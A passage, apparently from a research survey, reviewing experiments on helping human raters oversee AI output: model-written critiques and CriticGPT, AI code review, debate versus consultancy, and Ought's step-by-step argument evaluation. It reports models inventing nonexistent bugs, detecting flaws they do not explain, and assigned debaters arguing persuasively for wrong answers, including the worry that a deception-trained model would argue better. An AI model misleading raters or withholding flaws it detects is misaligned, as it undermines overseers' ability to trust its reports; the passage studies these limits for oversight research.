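Those figures also come only from summaries known to contain an error. When a summary has no errors, a rater is wrong to accept any critique of it. Working alone, raters found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found fault with 78%, and the average score fell to 4.9. Some of that drop was probably deserved, but these summaries had no reference answers, so it is unclear how much. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one.

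### Time saved, and a comparison task that the team dropped

Raters who saw critiques took slightly longer in the main experiment, apparently because they had more flaws to write down. Each additional critique was associated with about one extra minute. An earlier trial also varied how many model critiques the raters saw.

| Critiques shown | Minutes per task | Critiques reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 | 0.74 |
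| Four | 5.82 | 1.06 |
| Eight | 6.26 | 1.31 |

With assistance, the time per reported critique fell from about eight and a half minutes to under five. Total time hardly changed, but there was little to save because the task took people at most about ten minutes. Saunders and colleagues expected assistance to help more on harder tasks but warned that their result might not generalize to them.

They also tried highlighting supporting quotations in the passage. This saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. A simple program that highlighted the longest run of text shared by critique and passage saved almost as much time.

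Before asking raters to list flaws, the team had them compare answers, which is closer to what raters do in RLHF. The team used the combined judgement of five unaided raters as a reference and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques made comparisons faster, but the gain in accuracy was small and within the noise. The team dropped the task because detecting an effect would have taken much more labelling.

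Using the judgments of five unaided raters as the reference may have hidden some of the benefit of assistance. If all five overlook a subtle error, a rater who catches it with help and changes their choice is counted as wrong. Even so, the published improvement is in how many flaws raters list, while RLHF usually trains on which answer they choose. A rater can list three more minor flaws in each of two summaries and still prefer the same one.

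### When a model can detect a flaw but not explain it

A critique can help a rater only with the flaws it describes. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well their model could identify bad answers with how well it could explain what was wrong with them. They called the difference the gap between discrimination and critique.

Besides writing critiques, the model estimated the probability that an answer contained any flaw. To compare the two abilities, the team used each to choose between two answers to the same question, then compared the quality of the chosen answers. For discrimination, they chose the answer with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. For critique, the model criticised both answers, a rater judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the problem was, and the team chose the answer with the less serious problem. If the probabilities led to better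 choices, they contained information about quality that the critiques did not convey.

On the summaries, the probabilities led to better choices than the critiques did, by about the same margin for small and large models. The probabilities also did better on the logic puzzles. The critiques did better on addition problems and multiple-choice reading questions. The team suspected this was because a perfect checker had thrown out every false critique. In a further test with pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, the probabilities separated the two better than the critiques did, even when the model wrote many critiques and kept the one it scored highest.

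Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise a rater's writing style and guess that this person's summaries are often flawed, without recognising the particular errors it fails to mention. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain how.

By contrast, McAleese and colleagues later found that a critic could catch bugs a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to recognise code in which someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, their critic still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can find. The team left the study of this gap for future work.

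The gap matters because if a model estimates a 90% chance that something is wrong but cannot identify the flaw, the rater has to find it unaided or take the warning on trust.

### Code with planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for real users. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained with RLHF on raters' judgements of critiques. The raters came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years of Python experience.

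The team paid raters to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, so that the location of each bug was known, and to describe each one as if they had found it in review. The raters also tried to make sure that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, taken from answers where a rater had already noticed a clear problem. These were more natural than the inserted bugs, but easier to find and less serious. This set therefore excluded bugs that nobody had noticed, which are the ones raters most need help finding.

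Other raters reviewed the code by hand. They could run it and consult manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons, in order of importance: people wrote fewer comments, they often lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the model, but considered their raters representative of those who train such systems.

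Raters then compared critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but it measures preference rather than accuracy. Raters saw a description of the known bug while they compared, which helped them notice when a critique missed it. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about which critique was better overall.

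### Catching bugs and inventing them

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did, and it reported more trivial problems. In the "/safedir" example, it correctly identified the security hole but also listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything else.

The two tendencies are connected. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is that one of them describes a real bug and that another is false. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by having the model draft 28 critiques of each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

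r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score for the critique, n is the number of passages of code it comments on, and λ sets how much length counts. Raising λ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. The team could not say which setting would be best for training, because that would have required a separate training run for each one.

The study also tested raters working with CriticGPT. The raters started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but they did not catch more bugs than CriticGPT.

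This may be because the raters often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. Deleting a comment can remove an invented bug but cannot uncover one the critic missed, so raters who mostly deleted comments could hardly report more bugs than the critic had already listed.

At a similar level of completeness, the human-model teams made fewer false or trivial complaints than the model alone did at any setting of λ. People were therefore removing bad comments more selectively than the model could by writing shorter critiques. Compared with people working alone, the teams reported more real bugs but also more invented ones, so a developer has to decide whether the additional real bugs justify the additional false reports.

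### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a rater had already called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the rater decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the score substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor scores to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

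The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported something, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so these figures do not mean that critiques made raters four times as good at finding serious problems. The total number of problems found depends on the share of answers that the critic flagged, which the published results do not give.

Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers and the two rates hold.

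| Procedure | Answers reviewed | Serious problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at everything, no critiques | 1,000 | 60 |
| Critic flags 200, raters review those | 200 | 48 |
| Critic flags 250, raters review those | 250 | 60 |
| Critic flags 500, raters review those | 500 | 120 |

Raters who reviewed flagged answers with a critique reported four times as many problems per answer reviewed, which is a fair basis for comparison, as raters who took an ordinary second look. If the critic flags fewer than a quarter of the answers, raters find fewer problems in total than they would by looking at everything again, but they also do far less work.

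Some of that advantage may come from the critic choosing the right answers to review, and some from the critique explaining what was wrong. To separate the two, the team would have needed raters who reviewed the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. There was also no reference answer, so the 24% may include cases in which a persuasive critique led the rater to report a flaw that wasn't there.

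### Choosing the correct program

The same team ran one experiment that directly measured how often raters chose correctly. For difficult programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Some saw critiques of both solutions.

The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critic was not capable enough to spot the bugs in one attempt at each solution, whereas they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get any correct solutions to problems this hard. They used an early critic and didn't test whether more attempts would help.

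Model-written critiques also had no clear effect on accuracy in the 2022 comparison task. In both OpenAI projects, critiques helped raters find more flaws, but neither project showed that they helped raters choose the better answer. Both negative results involve critics that are weak by current standards, and the first was too small to rule out a modest benefit. They are still a reason not to treat the number of flaws found as a measure of how reliably raters choose.

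### Developers who start from an AI review

A controlled experiment outside OpenAI gave less encouraging results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review short programs of 75 to 528 lines with a total of 48 planted issues, from duplicated code to logic errors. People had written the programs, but the task was otherwise much like that of someone rating model output.

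The team asked each developer to review three different programs: one without help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers prepared this last review themselves but presented it as automatically generated, to imitate a perfect tool. Not every developer finished all three, and the team analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

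| | No help | GPT-4 review |
|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Issues reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 |

GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers who started from them added little. These developers kept an average of 89% of GPT-4's points and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Their reviews were longer, but most of the additional points were minor. In one program, GPT-4 missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

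Even the perfect review did not save developers time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. They kept nearly all of the review's points, but this condition cannot reveal over-reliance, because trust and careful checking lead to the same result when every comment is correct.

The experiment was small. It estimated that a GPT-4 review had almost exactly zero effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving those odds to doubling them. The shift in attention is clearer than any effect on accuracy.

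CriticGPT improved reviews and GPT-4 did not, perhaps because only CriticGPT was better at finding problems than the people it was helping. It caught far more planted bugs than the raters did, so they could gain a great deal by accepting its comments. GPT-4 found slightly fewer planted issues than the unaided developers, so anyone who let it direct their attention was following a weaker reviewer.

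Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI review only after they have submitted their own, but developers may not like that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared, in a field experiment at a Swedish company, AI reviews that appeared at the start with an assistant that developers could question when they wanted. Developers generally preferred the AI review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

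### AI review of whole codebases

The programs in these controlled experiments were short. In ordinary software work, a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase) may touch many files, and a bug may depend on code outside the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted programming has increased the number of pull requests beyond what people can review. At one mid-sized company, managers told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew just as fast, and AI review largely replaced human review.

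Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a version of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, built to review code. It can read the whole codebase and run code. They say that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was unsuitable for practical use. With access to the codebase, the reviewer found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

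They deliberately gave up some real bugs to avoid false alarms, since developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If a real bug would have cost an hour, the comment is worthwhile once it has about a 21% chance of being correct. If the problem would have cost only ten minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. A reviewer should therefore mention a doubtful security hole but keep quiet about a doubtful matter of style. The team sets the balance differently for the automatic checks it uses in training, where false alarms matter less and missed errors more.

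Within OpenAI, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that developers find many of the comments useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because an author may make an unnecessary change to satisfy the reviewer or ignore a correct warning. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but they had no comparison group. They call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

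AI reviewers have improved quickly when tested on their own. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test from bugs that people had confirmed in real projects. Each AI reviewer saw the pull request that had introduced a bug, but wasn't told it contained one. On public projects, the best model of February 2026 named the bug in its five most important comments 47.7% of the time, and by July the best model did so 71.9% of the time.

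Some of the bugs were found only after the project had accepted the change, so human reviewers had presumably missed them. The best model caught 64.2% of these, which suggests it could add a good deal to human review. Performance was worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on distant parts of the code. It dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private projects, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project. The test counts only known bugs, so it does not measure how many false alarms a developer would have to read.

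It also leaves open how well people do with such a reviewer's help. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the effects on code reviewers that need controlled study. Yang and colleagues cite the 2024 experiment as a reason for caution, although its GPT-4 reviews were far weaker than current ones. If developers still keep most of an AI reviewer's comments and add few of their own, a better reviewer should help them catch more bugs, but they would do about as well as the AI alone and seldom catch what it misses.

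### Four raters and one critique

A shared critique may also make raters' judgements more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with one paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8, where 3 is a clear rejection and 8 a clear acceptance. ChatGPT-5.1 then wrote a detailed critique without a score. Four new raters, given that critique, scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, all next to the acceptance threshold.

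Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the middle. Chance could also explain this, since there was one paper and four raters in each group. The groups contained different people, and the original scores date from after the rebuttal to the reviews. The researchers treat neither set of scores as correct.

All four raters found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the critique improved their work. Only two opened the paper, so the other two could not have noticed a flaw that the critique left out. Averaging the four scores would not remove an error that they all took from the same critique.

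## Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In a debate, two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a rater, called the judge, picks the answer that seems right. Each debater has a reason to point out what a single critique would leave out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. They assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that debaters who want to win therefore do best by telling the truth.

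### How the experiments work

Most of the early experiments with human raters used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The texts they used were mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The later ones kept only the hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all careful readers got right. The experimenters kept two of each question's four options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one.

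*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the main concern of a machine-run alien ship that has trapped a group of humans. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the same line, in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One side argued that masters who want undamaged captives are probably bounty hunters. The other replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The quotation is genuine, but it doesn't settle the question, and someone who hasn't read the story can't confirm that bounty hunters never appear in it.

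In the standard set-up, the experimenter assigns each debater one of two answers to a question about the story. The debaters can read the story, while the rater sees only the question and the answers. Both debaters write an opening argument, then respond to each other for one or more rounds. They may quote short passages, and software marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. The rater then chooses an answer and often gives a probability.

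Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the rater can ask questions. The experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time and does not tell the rater when.

### One and two turns of argument

The first of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit. Fourteen experienced writers argued for assigned answers in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a rater chose their answer. The 194 raters, recruited online, had 90 seconds with the story. They worked under three conditions in turn: with the story alone, with the story and the quotations, and with the story, quotations and arguments.

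Raters were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. The arguments did not improve accuracy. Quotations also cut the median time from 69 to 54 seconds, and with arguments it was 57 seconds. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the raters said they mistrusted the arguments. Raters who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

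Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently, so neither side could expose the other's mistakes. They then ran the two-turn experiment, in which professional writers added a counter-argument to each argument. This time the team tested 32 raters, kept the better-performing half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Raters could also abstain, and the scoring at first rewarded answering when a rater was at least 60% sure. The team later raised this threshold to 75%.

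| What raters saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations, 60% rule | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| The same plus both turns of argument, 60% rule | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations, 75% rule | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| The same plus both turns of argument, 75% rule | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

When raters under the 60% rule did not abstain, they were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the stricter rule, the arguments barely changed the share of wrong answers.

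### Human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave raters no direct access to the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and raters. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. A consultant could write twice as much, so the rater received the same amount of text per round as in a debate.

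The rater decided when to stop, and received the score

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the rater finally gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A rater who stopped immediately and gave both answers 50% would score −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages raters from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

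| Who argued | Method | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, raters were right ten percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04), and debates were 68% as long as consultancies. Only human debate earned raters a better average score than declining to judge. Raters in the other conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but the scoring formula deducts heavily for confident mistakes and slightly for every extra round.

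The evidence for the ten-point gap is moderate because the team introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The team estimated that even people who had read the story would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

The raters' mistakes suggest why an opponent helped. In 52% of the consultancies they misjudged, the rater never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. The most common problem in the debates they misjudged was the honest debater's failure to use important evidence, which occurred in 46% of them. In a third of these debates, the rater stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing sides.

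GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Raters were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Because raters usually noticed when the consultant was wrong, an opponent could add little.

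### Model debaters

Better results with models followed within months. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds and contained at most 900 words. Raters were told to trust only verified quotations.

The study recruited 30 raters and kept 21 after training. It chose those who agreed with other raters and explained their decisions well. It did not use the reference answers to select raters because such answers would not exist in real use. After five weeks of practice, each rater received 47 questions about different stories.

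| Help | Rater accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, only the question and two answers | 60% |
| Consultancy | 78% |
| Debate | 88% |

Raters judged debates equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Their confidence was also a fairly good guide to whether they were right. Raters had at least 75% confidence in 65% of the judgements they made from transcripts, and 94% of these were correct.

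Raters spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements across all phases of the study, or at least nine minutes each on average. An ordinary reader takes 15 to 30 minutes to read a QuALITY story and then gets about 89% of the hard questions right, probably more on the clearest ones, which Khan and colleagues selected. Debate therefore saved perhaps half the time with little loss of accuracy. It could save far more time with a source of several hundred pages, but the team left open whether debate would still work with that much evidence.

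Debate may have succeeded partly because the debaters were bad at lying. The models often conceded when they were assigned the wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions, but they warn that their debaters had all been trained in ways that favour honesty. A model trained to deceive might argue more effectively for the wrong answer.

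### Why the results differ

The experiments compared debate with different baselines. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, raters in the comparison group had the quotations and could skim the story, so the team was testing what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues compared debate with no help at all, so their 28-point gain includes whatever raters learned from the quotations.

The quotations may account for much of this effect. When Khan and colleagues repeated the test with model raters, the raters were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, which fits the earlier finding that quotations helped people and arguments did not. The team did not test quotations alone with human raters. Even if quotations account for most of the effect, the opponent still matters, because a lone adviser assigned the wrong answer has no reason to pick out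 the passages that count against it.

Verification also matters because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story in which the wrong answer was true, and the rater would have no way to find out.

Longer debates are a less convincing explanation. The successful experiments allowed more rounds, and in the study by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after one round. But model raters in the 2024 study did best after one or two rounds, and the early experiment with two turns found no gain.

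Training probably helped the raters in the later studies, who had months of practice or weeks of training. Those in the first experiment had a minute and a half to decide and earned 15 cents per task plus 40 cents for each correct answer. But the selected raters in the two-turn experiment had five minutes and gained nothing from arguments, so neither haste nor carelessness can fully explain why arguments didn't help.

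### Contested claims about COVID-19

Raters are unlikely to have strong opinions about an obscure science-fiction story, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half the raters held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. The reference answers came from experts who had checked the claims against scientific articles.

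Raters gave an initial verdict, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then gave a final verdict. GPT-4o could cite sources. Each task took about 11 minutes. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All raters | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
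| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped raters with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points each. Its advantage over consultancy was large among mainstream raters, but among sceptics it was too small to rule out chance. Consultancy did the most harm to mainstream raters who started with the right answer and then faced an adviser arguing for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of them still gave the right answer at the end.

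The gain also appeared on tasks without hidden text, but it was much smaller than on the stories. Raters were also overconfident. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Raters scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so even after debate the stated probabilities were only slightly better.

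### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy looks bad in these studies partly because the experimenters made the adviser wrong so often. Real assistants usually give the answer they consider most likely, which on many tasks is usually correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who use AI typically review one model's answer, and that debate showed its advantage over consultancy when the adviser was wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues also mention criticism of this kind of consultancy as a benchmark. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used model raters, an adviser free to choose its own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions.

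Michael and colleagues reply that they designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned only to sound truthful. Telling an adviser to defend the wrong answer lets researchers study this danger before it arises on its own. The even split between right and wrong answers also makes the comparison with debate fair, because the rater starts with no reason to favour either answer in both methods.

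The published results make it possible to estimate how much depends on the even split. If the adviser is right with probability q, the rater's expected accuracy is

q × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the adviser is wrong).

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong | Even split | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisers, hidden stories | about 88% | 60% | 74% | 84% |
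| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 84% | 37% | 60% | 70% |

The 88% follows from the other two consultancy figures if the adviser was right in about half the sessions. The COVID-19 figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for advisers who agreed with the rater and advisers who disagreed.

On these numbers, consultancy would match debate once the adviser was right about 86% of the time on the stories, or about 70% of the time on the COVID-19 claims. The objection is therefore correct about overall accuracy, because a single opinion from a good enough adviser does at least as well as a debate and takes less work to produce.

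But a rater with such a good adviser would do about as well by accepting everything it recommended. If an adviser on the stories is right 95% of the time, the formula gives the rater an accuracy of about 87%, eight points below the assistant-alone baseline. The rater is useful only for catching the 5% of answers the adviser gets wrong, and here debate had a clear advantage. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer about a story, raters accepted it 40% of the time, compared with 16% in debates. For the COVID-19 claims, the figures were 63% and 30%.

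This comparison of false acceptance rates has two weaknesses, which bias it in opposite directions. People who have learned that an adviser is usually right will probably question it less, and so accept more of its mistakes. But an assistant that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully than someone whose task is to deceive. Experiments in which people freely question a usually correct model come closer to ordinary use.

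### A stronger debater and unfamiliar technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than GPT-4o, as debaters and consultants. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Each of the 507 participants judged only one debate or consultancy.

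The debaters in this study knew more about the subject than the raters did, but no source text was hidden from the raters. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The team recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about the topic to see whether debate changed minds in the right direction.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
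| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the raters in this group started below 50%, so their average would have risen towards 50% even if some of them had only abandoned a wrong belief and guessed. The percentages imply that the group had about 90 members, and in a group of that size a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The final nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

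Accuracy was highest when the team combined the separate verdicts of several raters who had read a debate, using a vote that gave more weight to confident verdicts. Discussion among the raters did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. As in the 2024 study, raters' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Among raters who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it, about three-quarters of the judgements made with at least 75% confidence were correct.

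Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the rater lacks, and less when the rater has to give up an existing belief. That would explain why the gains were largest on hidden stories. This study cannot isolate the effect of debater strength, because the tasks, raters and scoring all changed along with the model. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, so some reference answers may be wrong.

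### Detective stories without verified quotations

A second experiment from October 2026 again used stories the rater could not read, and found no benefit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a short detective story. For the innocent suspect, the team chose the character whom readers of the story had most often suspected. The team told the debaters not to invent facts, but raters had no verified quotations to check their claims against.

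The 369 participants each judged one debate after a practice round and could earn an extra 50 cents for a correct verdict. Overall, they were right about 52% of the time. The researchers had altered most of the debates to make one side more persuasive, but participants were also right about half the time in the unaltered debates, so the alterations alone do not explain the low accuracy.

Altering a side's rhetorical style shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. Only 30% of raters correctly identified which side was using an altered style. Those raters were less likely to follow that side, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

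Raters were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, they used only four stories and kept the order the same within each, with that debater speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. If the first two stories were easier, they could produce the same gap without any effect of order. The stories did differ greatly in difficulty, with accuracy per story ranging from 29% to 72% among raters who explained their decisions.

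Several differences probably explain why raters in the 2024 study did better, at 88%. They had weeks of training and verified quotations, and every careful reader agreed on the answers to their questions. A detective story is written to mislead, and its decisive clue may be a detail that the honest debater mentions only in passing. Raters who reported the highest confidence in their verdicts on the detective stories were right less than half the time, so a developer would have gained nothing by keeping only the confident judgements.

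## Judging an argument one step at a time

In the debates about hidden stories, one rater followed the whole exchange. An argument of several hundred steps would need many raters, each judging a step or two without seeing the rest. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks people can divide this way without losing something important.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, had already made this question its main project. It called the idea factored cognition, in which a group of people solves a complex problem although each sees only a small part of it. Andreas Stuhlmüller's presentation *Factored Cognition* (2018) introduced the project as research on AI alignment. If reasoning can be divided this way, raters could together check an argument that none of them could take in alone.

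### An experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert and people in every role. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the aim was to learn whether debate and related methods could work.

For each of 51 reviews, an Ought employee read the text and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and this judgement served as the reference answer. The employee then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and quotations. A second person who had read the review tried to undermine each step using only quotations.

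Raters did not see the review. Some saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four raters judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. For comparison, it also collected judgements of the claim alone, and of the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

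| What raters saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule for combining the raters' estimates after seeing the data, and chose it separately for each row. Raters who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims, yet the fitted rule still gives them an accuracy of 55%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. The quotations seem to have helped, but the subclaims added only one or two correct verdicts. Some raters in the last row also had more text to read, so the study doesn't show that the extra layer improved anything.

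Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and the fitted rule in the last row accepted only one. This rule took roughly the lowest estimate that any rater gave for a step and rejected the whole claim if that estimate was below 23%. It also rejected more than half the true claims. A less extreme rule took the estimate a quarter of the way up from the lowest and accepted the claim only if that estimate exceeded 50%. With this rule, accuracy fell below 60% and nine of the 25 false claims passed.

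### Why raters missed the flaws

Raters disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average rated most of the false claims and subclaims as more likely true than false.

In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the less extreme rule, raters had not noticed that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the review discussed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its politics. The mistake was in inferring the claim from the subclaims, which the second writer could not explain with a quotation.

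Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but these clues were scattered over a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to 200. The request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice* misled OpenAI's model in much the same way.

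Raters also rejected 12 true claims under this rule. Mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of the rejections. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. A critic can make a film sound good over a whole paragraph without saying so in any one sentence, and a few short quotations won't convey that.

Ought proposed letting the second writer explain flaws in words, making each step simpler, and building larger arguments. Larger arguments would put more pressure on the rule that every step must pass. Suppose raters correctly pass a sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. A sound argument then survives with probability

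0.9⁴ ≈ 66% for four steps, and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% for twenty.

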